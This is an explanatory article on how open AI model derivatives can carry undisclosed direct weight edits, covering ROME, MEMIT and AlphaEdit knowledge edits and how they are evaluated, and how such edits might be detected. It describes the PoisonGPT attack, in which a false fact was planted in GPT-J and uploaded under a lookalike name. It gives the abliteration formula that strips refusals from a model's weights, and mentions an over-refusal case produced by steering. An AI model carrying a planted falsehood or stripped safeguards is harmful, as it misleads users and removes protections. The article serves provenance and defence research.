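# Tracking Direct Weight Edits Across Families of Open AI Models

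## Open models, their derivatives and direct weight edits

An open model is an AI model, most often a language model, whose weights anyone can download, though its training data and code may stay closed. The weights are the numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine what the model does. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Anyone who has a checkpoint can change it and publish the result as a new model, which is called a derivative of the original, or parent, model. They can change it through further training, merging it with other models, rounding the weights to make the file smaller, or a direct weight edit, in which someone computes a change and writes it into chosen matrices without an ordinary training run. A derivative's lineage is the chain or tree of parents it came from.

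Much of this activity takes place on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts and distributes models). Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, a paper on measuring kinship between models, reported that the hub held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 151,448 derivatives on the hub by the summer of 2026, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found that only 18 descend directly from IBM's own model, while the other 128 descend from other derivatives.

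A company that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that copies of open models stay in circulation, often after many stages of modification and in several jurisdictions.

A small invented lineage makes the difficulty concrete:

- B is the original model, as its developer released it.
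- E is B with one direct weight edit, which its publisher does not disclose.
- F is a fine-tune of E: someone trained E further on examples of their own.
- G is a separate fine-tune of B, with no edit anywhere behind it.
- M is an equal merge of F and G, the average of their weights.
- Q is a quantized copy of M, with the weights rounded to fewer bits so that it runs on smaller machines.

Suppose someone downloads Q to run on a laptop. The edit in E may have changed one fact, so that the model now gives Singapore as the capital of Malaysia, an example from *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Or it may have suppressed the model's refusals. The user can't find out from Q's page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes an optional field for the parent, which for a quantized copy is the model before rounding, so Q's page would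 name M at most. The edit happened three steps earlier, and the people who published F, M and Q may all have acted in good faith without knowing about it.

### Weight matrices and weight differences

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. Multiplying an input vector by a matrix W gives an output vector, in which each number is the sum of the input numbers weighted by the entries in one row of W. With the three-by-three W on the left below, the input (1, 0, 2) gives the output (4, 1, 2). The top row gives the first output number, 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 4.

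The weight difference, written ΔW, is a derivative's matrix minus the matching matrix of its parent. Here someone has added a ΔW to W:

```
      W                  ΔW               W + ΔW
  2   0   1          2   1  −1          4   1   0
  1   3   0     +    4   2  −2     =    5   5  −2
  0   1   1          6   3  −3          6   4  −2
```

All nine entries changed, but six numbers are enough to describe ΔW. It is the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (2, 1, −1), so each entry is one number from the column multiplied by one from the row. A matrix of this form has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it, and a three-by-three matrix has rank at most three.

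The row determines which inputs the edit affects, and the column what it adds to their outputs. For the input (1, 0, 2), the row gives 2×1 + 1×0 − 1×2 = 0, so the edited matrix still returns (4, 1, 2). For the input (1, 1, 1), the row gives 2, so the edit adds twice the column to the output, changing it from (3, 4, 2) to (5, 8, 8). An edit can therefore change every entry of a matrix and still leave the output unchanged for many inputs. Knowledge edits, which are meant to change a model's answers about one fact, rely on this and use a formula to choose a suitable row and column.

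Describing an edit as a column multiplied by a row saves more numbers as the matrix gets larger. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, contains matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or 58.7 million entries. A column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336 total 18,432. If none of these numbers is zero, their product changes all 58.7 million entries, though rounding when the weights are saved may erase some of the smallest changes.

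Singular values are more informative than rank, which even a tiny further change can raise. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with columns and rows at right angles to those of the other pieces. The singular values are the sizes of those pieces, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. The ΔW above has one nonzero singular value, about 9.17. If a little further training adds 0.1 to each of its three diagonal entries, the rank rises from one to three, but the singular values become roughly 9.18, 0.10 and 0.01, so the edit still stands out. F's difference from B is also an edit plus ordinary training, though real training can be far larger relative to the edit than in this example.

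### Five operations on the weights

A direct weight edit changes chosen matrices and leaves the rest as they were. MEMIT, a widely used method for editing knowledge, takes each new fact as a single sentence. It searches for an internal vector that would lead the model to the new answer, then solves an equation for the ΔW that produces this vector. It needs no training set, but it does need ordinary text to record how the chosen layers normally respond, so that the edit can disturb those responses as little as possible. MEMIT's developers ran 44 million tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model to do this. That takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and about 40 for Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues got similar editing performance from less than 0.3% of the tokens, which cuts the preparation to a few minutes. Each edit is then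 quick. *EAMET* (2025) reports 57,822 seconds for 10,000 facts with MEMIT, a little under six seconds each. Abliteration, which suppresses refusals, uses a different calculation and also needs no training run.

Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on new examples, and it needs the most hardware. Besides the weights, the training program must store a gradient for each weight (which way to move it) and running statistics of those gradients, often at higher precision. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*.

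The effect of fine-tuning on ΔW depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which scores or preferences steer the model, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged, counting any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. The weights that did change under reinforcement learning were so scattered that the average rank of ΔW, in the four models where the team computed it, was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A rank-one edit can change every entry while having the lowest possible rank, so counting changed entries is a poor way to look for one.

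Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is fine-tuning with a cap on the rank of ΔW. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, whose product, times a constant, is ΔW. The person training the model chooses the rank. A rank-one adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, counted the same way as the 18,432 for a single matrix. LoRA needs training data, as full fine-tuning does, but much less memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to the method, estimates that LoRA takes about 67% of the computing that full fine-tuning does.

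A rank-one difference between two models' weights does not by itself prove that anyone made a direct edit, because merging a rank-one LoRA adapter changes each adapted matrix in exactly the same form. People have practical reasons to train such adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank one was enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The number of changed matrices offers a clue, since LoRA tends to work best when applied to all of them, whereas a knowledge edit changes only a few.

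Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually matrix by matrix. It needs no training data and very little computing power. *Model Merging* (2026) describes people making new models on consumer hardware by choosing a few mixing coefficients, and reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for checking lineage, observes that every mainstream method yields a linear or nearly linear combination of the parents' matrices. In the example, M's difference from B is half of F's plus half of G's, so whatever remains of the edit in F reaches M at half strength.

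Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, typically sixteen per block of weights in a 4-bit copy. It needs no training run, though some schemes use a sample of text to choose the rounding. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B takes 4.4 gigabytes, while a model with that many parameters ordinarily takes about 15. For a quantized copy, ΔW is the rounding error, which affects nearly every entry and has no simple low-rank pattern.

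Quantization can leave a model's parent easy to identify and still change the weights more than many fine-tunes do. Bin Adil and Aamir compared that Mistral copy with its parent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction, and got 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Ritch uses a distance that runs from 0 for equivalent weights to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. A 4-bit copy was 0.258 from its parent, while the median for 59 fine-tunes was 0.141. The change from rounding is quite possibly also larger than the change from editing one matrix.

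### Ancestry, detection and effect

Casper and colleagues give two questions for research on the origins of open models: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" For direct edits the second of these needs splitting, which makes three:

- Which model does this one descend from?
- Has anyone edited it?
- What did the edit do?

People often run them together, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

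*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights and then adapts them. Shared architecture or code is not enough. Similar behaviour is not enough either, because developers can train a new model on an older one's outputs (distillation), and the two will then answer alike without sharing weights. In the four distilled pairs that Ritch could measure, the median distance between the new model and the older one was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models.

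A test can identify a model's ancestry correctly and still miss an edit. A good test might trace Q back to B, but it would have given the same result if F had been a fine-tune of B and E had never existed. *modelDNA* sorts models into eight classes, including exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune and likely merge, but it has no class for edited models. Ritch lists as an open question how far a single new fact would move a model on the *Spanner* scale.

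The most direct way to detect an edit is to compute the weight difference ΔW and look for a suspicious pattern in it. This requires a trusted reference, which is a copy of the parent that the investigator knows matches the publisher's release. If the only available reference is the edited model E, the comparison covers only changes made after the edit, so it cannot reveal the edit itself.

Even a perfectly recovered ΔW does not directly show which fact changed. Its row and column are thousands of unlabeled numbers, and someone has to run the model to learn what they do. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) addresses this problem for knowledge edits. Its method trains a prefix, 16 extra input positions in front of a prompt, using 1,000 edited facts and the model's predictions from before those edits. The same prefix is then used for edits outside the training set. Training took less than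 two hours per model on one processor, and using the prefix added almost nothing to the running time. A user may also notice an effect without knowing its cause. Q's odd answer about Malaysia, for example, could just as well come from a mistake in F's training data.

Researchers use two measures to describe errors in tests for ancestry and for edits. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases, such as unrelated pairs or unedited models, that a test wrongly flags. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

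A test with a high AUROC can still miss many related pairs when its false-positive rate is kept low. In Ritch's comparison of ancestry methods, HuRef and Trace had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.959 on a set of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, HuRef found 87% of the related pairs and Trace found 67%. Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to measure rates as low as 1% reliably. If nearly all of the 3.27 million models on Hugging Face were free of edits, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, so they set the thresholds of *modelDNA* to make false accusations less likely, accepting that it will miss some real relationships.

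## Rank-one knowledge edits and their side effects

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one new fact into one weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test an idea about where language models store facts. They gave 1,000 factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and scrambled its representation of the subject in each one. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones raised the probability again. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

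Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. A feed-forward part is a pair of matrices that process each token's vector separately, while a layer's attention part moves information between tokens. ROME edits the second matrix of one of these pairs. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector that enters W when the model reads a subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out, which carries what the model has learned about the subject.

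### From a fact to a weight difference

Suppose the publisher of E used ROME to insert the false claim that Singapore is the capital of Malaysia. ROME first computes a key for Malaysia. It puts short random openings before the name, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token each time, and averages these vectors.

Next it searches for a new value. It tries out vectors in place of W's normal output at that token, looking for one that makes the model likely to complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The search also penalizes any change in how the model completes "Malaysia is a", so that the model still treats Malaysia as a country. The weights stay as they were throughout the search. Only then does the program compute the edited matrix W':

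```
W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)
```

- k is the key for the subject, and v is the new value.
- Wk is the output that the original matrix gives for k, so v − Wk is the gap that the edit has to close.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. It records which directions ordinary keys use, and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row.
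- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, which sets the size of the edit.
- Λ is the column of the rank-one edit, and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is its row.

Multiplying W' by k cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v. Of the many matrices that map k to v, W' has the smallest total squared error on the ordinary keys in K.

### Why other outputs move

A two-by-two case shows what else changes. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so the edit is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0):

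```
     W             ΔW            W'
  1    0        −1    0        0    0
  0    1    +    1    0   =    1    1
```

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. But it also sends (0.6, 0.8), which the original matrix returned unchanged, to (0, 1.4). The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

The edit changes the output for any input x by the gap v − Wk multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. This fraction measures how much x overlaps with the edited key k. It is 1 for k itself, 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1), which is at right angles to k. The side effect is proportional to both this overlap and the size of the gap.

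C can reduce the damage to common keys, but it can increase the damage to others. Suppose ordinary text used the direction (0.6, 0.8) ten times as heavily as the direction at right angles to it. The formula would then tilt the edit's row away from (0.6, 0.8), and the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) would move only to about (0.51, 0.89). The output for (0, 1), which the simpler edit left unchanged, would move to about (0.64, 0.36).

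Keys in a real model are much longer. Those in the Llama-3.1-8B matrices described earlier have 14,336 numbers, so the keys of unrelated subjects can point in very different directions. But ROME's key identifies only the subject, Malaysia, so questions about its currency or language produce nearly the same key as questions about its capital, and side effects are most likely there. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations in the model's internal space.

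### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT extends the scheme to many facts at once. It gathers the keys and new values for a batch of facts, solves one least-squares problem for all of them, and spreads the change over several layers (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). The edit maps each key close to its new value without forcing an exact match. The ΔW in each layer can have a rank as high as the number of facts in the batch, so a large MEMIT edit lacks ROME's rank-one form.

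*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect existing knowledge. It takes a sample of stored keys, finds the directions in which they have almost no component, and confines the edit to those directions. Multiplying the edit by any stored key then gives zero or nearly zero. If (0.6, 0.8) were the only stored key in the small example, the edit's row would have to be perpendicular to it. The row (1, −0.75) is perpendicular and still sends k to v.

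| Input | Original output | ROME, C = identity | ROME, C weighted toward (0.6, 0.8) | Edit confined to the unused direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit in the last column protects (0.6, 0.8) completely but moves (0, 1) further than either version of ROME does. If the stored keys used both directions, no edit of this kind would be possible. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the knowledge in its sample. Suresh and Hariharan also point out that the program computes the protected directions only once, however many edits follow.

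### Implied facts and neighbouring facts

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it and leaves other facts alone. For example, if Singapore were the capital of Malaysia, a different river would run through the capital, but Malaysia's currency would stay the same. They collected 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, and generated questions for each edit whose answers should change or stay the same. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts before the edit.

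The editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. With ROME on GPT-J, the edited model got 53.8% of the logically implied answers right for random facts, but only 5.5% for popular subjects. The team also examined 200 failures of ROME on the first LLaMA model. The model repeated its old answer in just 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% with text such as "unknown", and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

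The key-value picture suggests why implied facts don't change along with the edited fact. A question about another subject uses another key, and if that key overlaps little with the edited key, the old answer stays. Meng and colleagues found that ROME works in only one direction. Changing which landmark the model associates with Seattle does not change which city it associates with the landmark. They also saw models invent supporting details. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

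Models newer than those in the 2023 tests have similar trouble. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with 100 single edits about popular subjects. The conventional models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 scored between 41% and 65% on questions about the subject's other attributes, whose answers should not have changed. These scores cover only successful edits, and which edits succeeded differed between conditions, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the models.

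An edit's apparent harm to other subjects depends on which subjects are tested. CounterFact, a dataset built by Meng and colleagues, tests close neighbours. For an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, these would be other places in Seattle. Single ROME edits lowered the neighbour score from 78.1 to 75.4 on GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 on GPT-J. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J on the new fact lowered it much further, to 10.3.

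Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, and its neighbour score fell from 89.5 to 69.0. On ZsRE, an older dataset that covers a much wider range of facts, the same number of edits left the corresponding score almost unchanged, at 31.9 before and 32.9 after. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE is insensitive to this kind of damage. Even the neighbour tests check only facts listed in advance, so they can't show which facts elsewhere in the model have unexpectedly gone wrong. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes this criticism of editing research generally.

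### Success when the model answers freely

Papers on model editing often report that nearly every edit works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute these high success rates largely to how researchers test the edits. They took questions that models had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, making each edit in a separate copy of the model. They then had the edited model answer as it would for a user. Llama-2-7B-chat got 38.5% right on average across six editing methods, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

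The average somewhat understates the performance of direct weight edits because it includes GRACE and WISE, which add components to a model and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On the newer Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 69.1%, compared with 98.7% under the usual test.

Teacher forcing is one of the two features of the usual test that most inflate the results. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester feeds the model the question together with the correct answer and collects all its predictions in a single pass. An early mistake therefore cannot affect the rest of the answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, ROME's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 93.0% to 85.1% when the model built on its own output instead of the correct answer.

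The other feature is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. In another comparison, ROME's score fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the output continued until the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to Qwen3-14B with freely generated answers. On a Llama-based reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, single edits succeeded 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. The model's visible reasoning often returned to the old fact. A method that looked up the new fact and supplied it as text succeeded 85% of the time. That method is the better choice for someone who only wants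 correct answers, but it doesn't change the weights, so a published checkpoint would not include the new fact.

### Collapse after one edit or many

With the original ROME code, a single edit could ruin a model. After an edit with certain facts from CounterFact, GPT-J could no longer do other tasks and repeated a single word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in the code. The formula uses the same key throughout, but the code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the plain prompt in others. The denominator then measures the overlap between two different vectors. When that overlap is close to zero, dividing by it can make the edit enormous.

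Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. The team made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. The combined score for the edited facts, their paraphrases and neighbouring facts was 57.5 with the original program and 80.2 with r-ROME, and the sudden collapses disappeared. Slower damage remained, with the neighbour score at 80.6 when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model but 59.5 after all 5,000 edits to the same copy. The edits also grew larger as they accumulated, a problem that Gupta and colleagues consider inherent in ROME.

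Yang and colleagues also used r-ROME and got far worse results. After 1,000 consecutive edits, Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 each answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. Scores on the lenient test were still only 3% to 11%, so strict scoring explains only part of the difference. The models and questions also differed from those in the GPT-J experiment. The correction seems to prevent collapse from a single faulty edit, but it doesn't make long series of edits safe.

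Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME's scores fell to nearly zero as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit did better. After the full series of edits, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions and 55.5% of their paraphrases, but it scored only 8.4% on unrelated questions and 8.6% on questions that required reasoning from the new facts. For comparison, the DeepSeek distillation scored 15.5% on unrelated questions before editing and 8.0% after a series of AlphaEdit changes, so editing roughly halved a score that was already poor.

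The harm done by a single sound edit is less clear. In the same experiment, one ROME edit lowered that 15.5% to 3.0% on average, whereas Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits on ordinary chat and base models. Reasoning models may be more fragile, since a long chain of thought gives an error more chances to spread, but the two teams' tests differ in too many ways to tell.

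Key overlap determines which inputs an edit affects. Ren and colleagues propose a complementary explanation for the spread of damage, based on what happens to the outputs. A model's internal vectors hardly vary in some directions. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value of these vectors was about 40 million times the smallest. A small change in a direction with little variation can therefore be huge relative to the usual variation there, and later layers may respond badly to it. Larger relative distortions were associated with worse scores for ROME and MEMIT, but the association was not significant for AlphaEdit. The team calls the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. A large distortion in a direction that the model never uses might do no harm.

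Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's reported success rates at 2,000 edits on the original models, and the method also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because those models arrange their layers differently. Even where the success rates matched the reported ones, the edited models produced incoherent text, and they could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused it.

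At around 5,000 edits, the success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 99% to 49%. An edit counts as a success if the model merely prefers the new answer to the old one, so 49% is no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits were meant to change its refusals.

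### PoisonGPT

Standard benchmarks would show that something was wrong with such a heavily edited model. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security set out to show that they can miss a single edit. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used ROME to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J.

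According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh thought most of them already knew about the edit and wanted to study it. MITRE, an American research organization, has since added the demonstration to the case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

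Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. This is the only benchmark result they report, and ToxiGen has little to do with the moon, the subject of the edit. The result does not support their stronger claim that all other facts stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the neighbour scores that Meng and colleagues measured on the same model. Mithril was also promoting a product for certifying where models come from. Still, the demonstration showed that a hub could host a model with a planted falsehood, and that a benchmark on another subject could miss it.

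A broader benchmark would not help much, because an edit that changes five answers in a test of 10,000 questions moves the score by at most 0.05 percentage points. Comparing the two models answer by answer would be more sensitive, but it requires a trusted copy of the parent, and ordinary fine-tuning changes many answers too. In the example chain, someone testing F would have to separate any traces of E's edit that survived fine-tuning from the changes from F's own training.

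The tests that do reveal side effects use questions about the edited fact's paraphrases, implications and neighbours. Researchers can write those questions because they made the edit themselves. Someone who downloads Q has no reason to ask about Malaysia rather than any other subject. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the new answer from the edited matrix itself, which doesn't require knowing what to ask.

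## How abliteration changes a model's weights and behaviour

Abliteration is a direct weight edit that suppresses a chat model's refusals. It changes how the model responds to a whole class of requests, unlike ROME, which changes what a model answers about one subject. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) laid the basis for abliteration in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and found that each model's refusals depended largely on a single direction in its internal vectors.

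To test this, the team removed each internal vector's component along the refusal direction, and the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Increasing that component made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. They also describe their result as an existence proof, and the result may not hold for larger or later models.

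### The form of the edit

Removing the direction while a model runs leaves the checkpoint as it was. Editing the weights has the same effect on the model's behaviour, and anyone who downloads the edited checkpoint gets the change too. For a matrix W whose output goes into the internal vectors, the edited matrix is:

```
W' = W − r(rᵀW)
```

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The row rᵀW shows how much each input to W contributes to the output along r. Multiplying the column r by this row gives the part of W whose output lies along r, and the edit subtracts that part. ΔW therefore has rank one for every matrix the edit changes.

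In a two-by-two example with r = (0.6, 0.8), the row rᵀW is (3, 8):

```
    W                ΔW                 W'
 5    0         −1.8   −4.8         3.2   −4.8
 0   10    +    −2.4   −6.4    =   −2.4    3.6
```

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (5, 10), which has a component of 11 along r. The edited matrix removes that component and gives (−1.6, 1.2). For the input (8, −3), both matrices give (40, −30), because that output is already at right angles to r.

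ROME fits the row to one subject, but in abliteration W and r determine the row, so the edit affects any input whose output has a component along r, whatever the subject. If the editor uses the same r for every matrix, the column also stays the same apart from its sign and scale.

The change to each matrix can be small. If a matrix with 4,096 rows wrote equally strongly in 4,096 perpendicular directions, removing one direction would give a ΔW about 1.6% the size of W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Real matrices are less even, so the figure varies.

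### Several directions, but still a low rank

Later research found that a single direction doesn't fully capture refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in all the models it covers. Any mixture of directions within a group also controls refusal, as long as no direction has a negative coefficient.

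*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related responses in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights. The categories ranged from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. The categories also shared many internal features, which may be why a single direction had seemed sufficient.

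Removing several directions gives ΔW a higher rank, but one that is still very low for matrices of this size. Removing k directions subtracts k column-times-row products, so the rank of ΔW is at most k. With five directions, 92,160 numbers would describe the change to one of the 58.7-million-entry matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) found low-rank weight differences in public checkpoints edited along several directions. In variants that use a different direction in each layer, each ΔW still has rank one, but matrices in different layers no longer share a column.

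### How it differs from a knowledge edit

A knowledge edit changes one or a few matrices, whereas abliteration usually applies the same operation to many matrices across the model. Abliteration is also easier to notice when using the model, because anyone can ask it for something that B refuses.

Publishers also often advertise abliteration. Hurtado notes that models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated" appear within days of major releases, while the page for PoisonGPT did not mention its false fact. But a checkpoint's name describes only that checkpoint, so even if E were an abliterated model whose name disclosed the edit, the people who published F, M and Q could still choose names that did not disclose it.

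### Effects on general ability

Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited models on the same benchmarks. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

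Such tests don't show whether a small loss comes from removing the refusal direction in particular or from removing any direction. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares the MMLU scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion weights after removal of either the refusal direction or a random one. Qwen3-32B changed most, falling from 74.7% to 72.6% without the refusal direction but scoring 74.8% without the random one. The other five models moved by less than one point in both conditions. Each score is based on 1,000 questions, so even the 2.1-point drop may be partly due to chance.

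Multiple-choice scores can also hide a decline in how well a model writes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 100 open-ended trivia questions, using another AI model to grade the answers. They compared original Llama-3 models with versions whose safeguards they had removed by either abliteration or fine-tuning. The abliterated versions scored about the same as the originals, while the fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower. The test was sensitive enough to detect the damage from fine-tuning, but it can't rule out problems in longer or more difficult writing.

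### Effects on unrelated behaviour

A model can keep its test scores and still behave differently. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task that gave the models nothing to refuse: predicting whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each made 21,600 predictions in total, covering 18 weeks. Each original and its abliterated version received the same briefing material, and the two originals never refused.

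The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. This gap appeared in both falling and rising weeks, so a rising market cannot explain it. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when they criticized their own predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market.

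The experiment covers one task in one language, Polish, and both edited models came from a single publisher whose procedure is not fully public. It also does not compare removing the refusal direction with removing a random one, so it does not show whether losing the refusal direction in particular made the models more optimistic.

Fafuła also had to discard the first results for the abliterated Gemma. Its files included an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions, so Fafuła repeated the run with the original model's template. A derivative can therefore behave differently from its parent for reasons unrelated to its weights.

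Abliteration can even improve performance on some tasks. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a model's internal vectors and asked whether it noticed. They would add a vector representing "bread", for example, and then ask the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They report these results for Gemma 3 27B:

| | Original model | Abliterated model |
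|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected thought when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the right concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injected thought when there is none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

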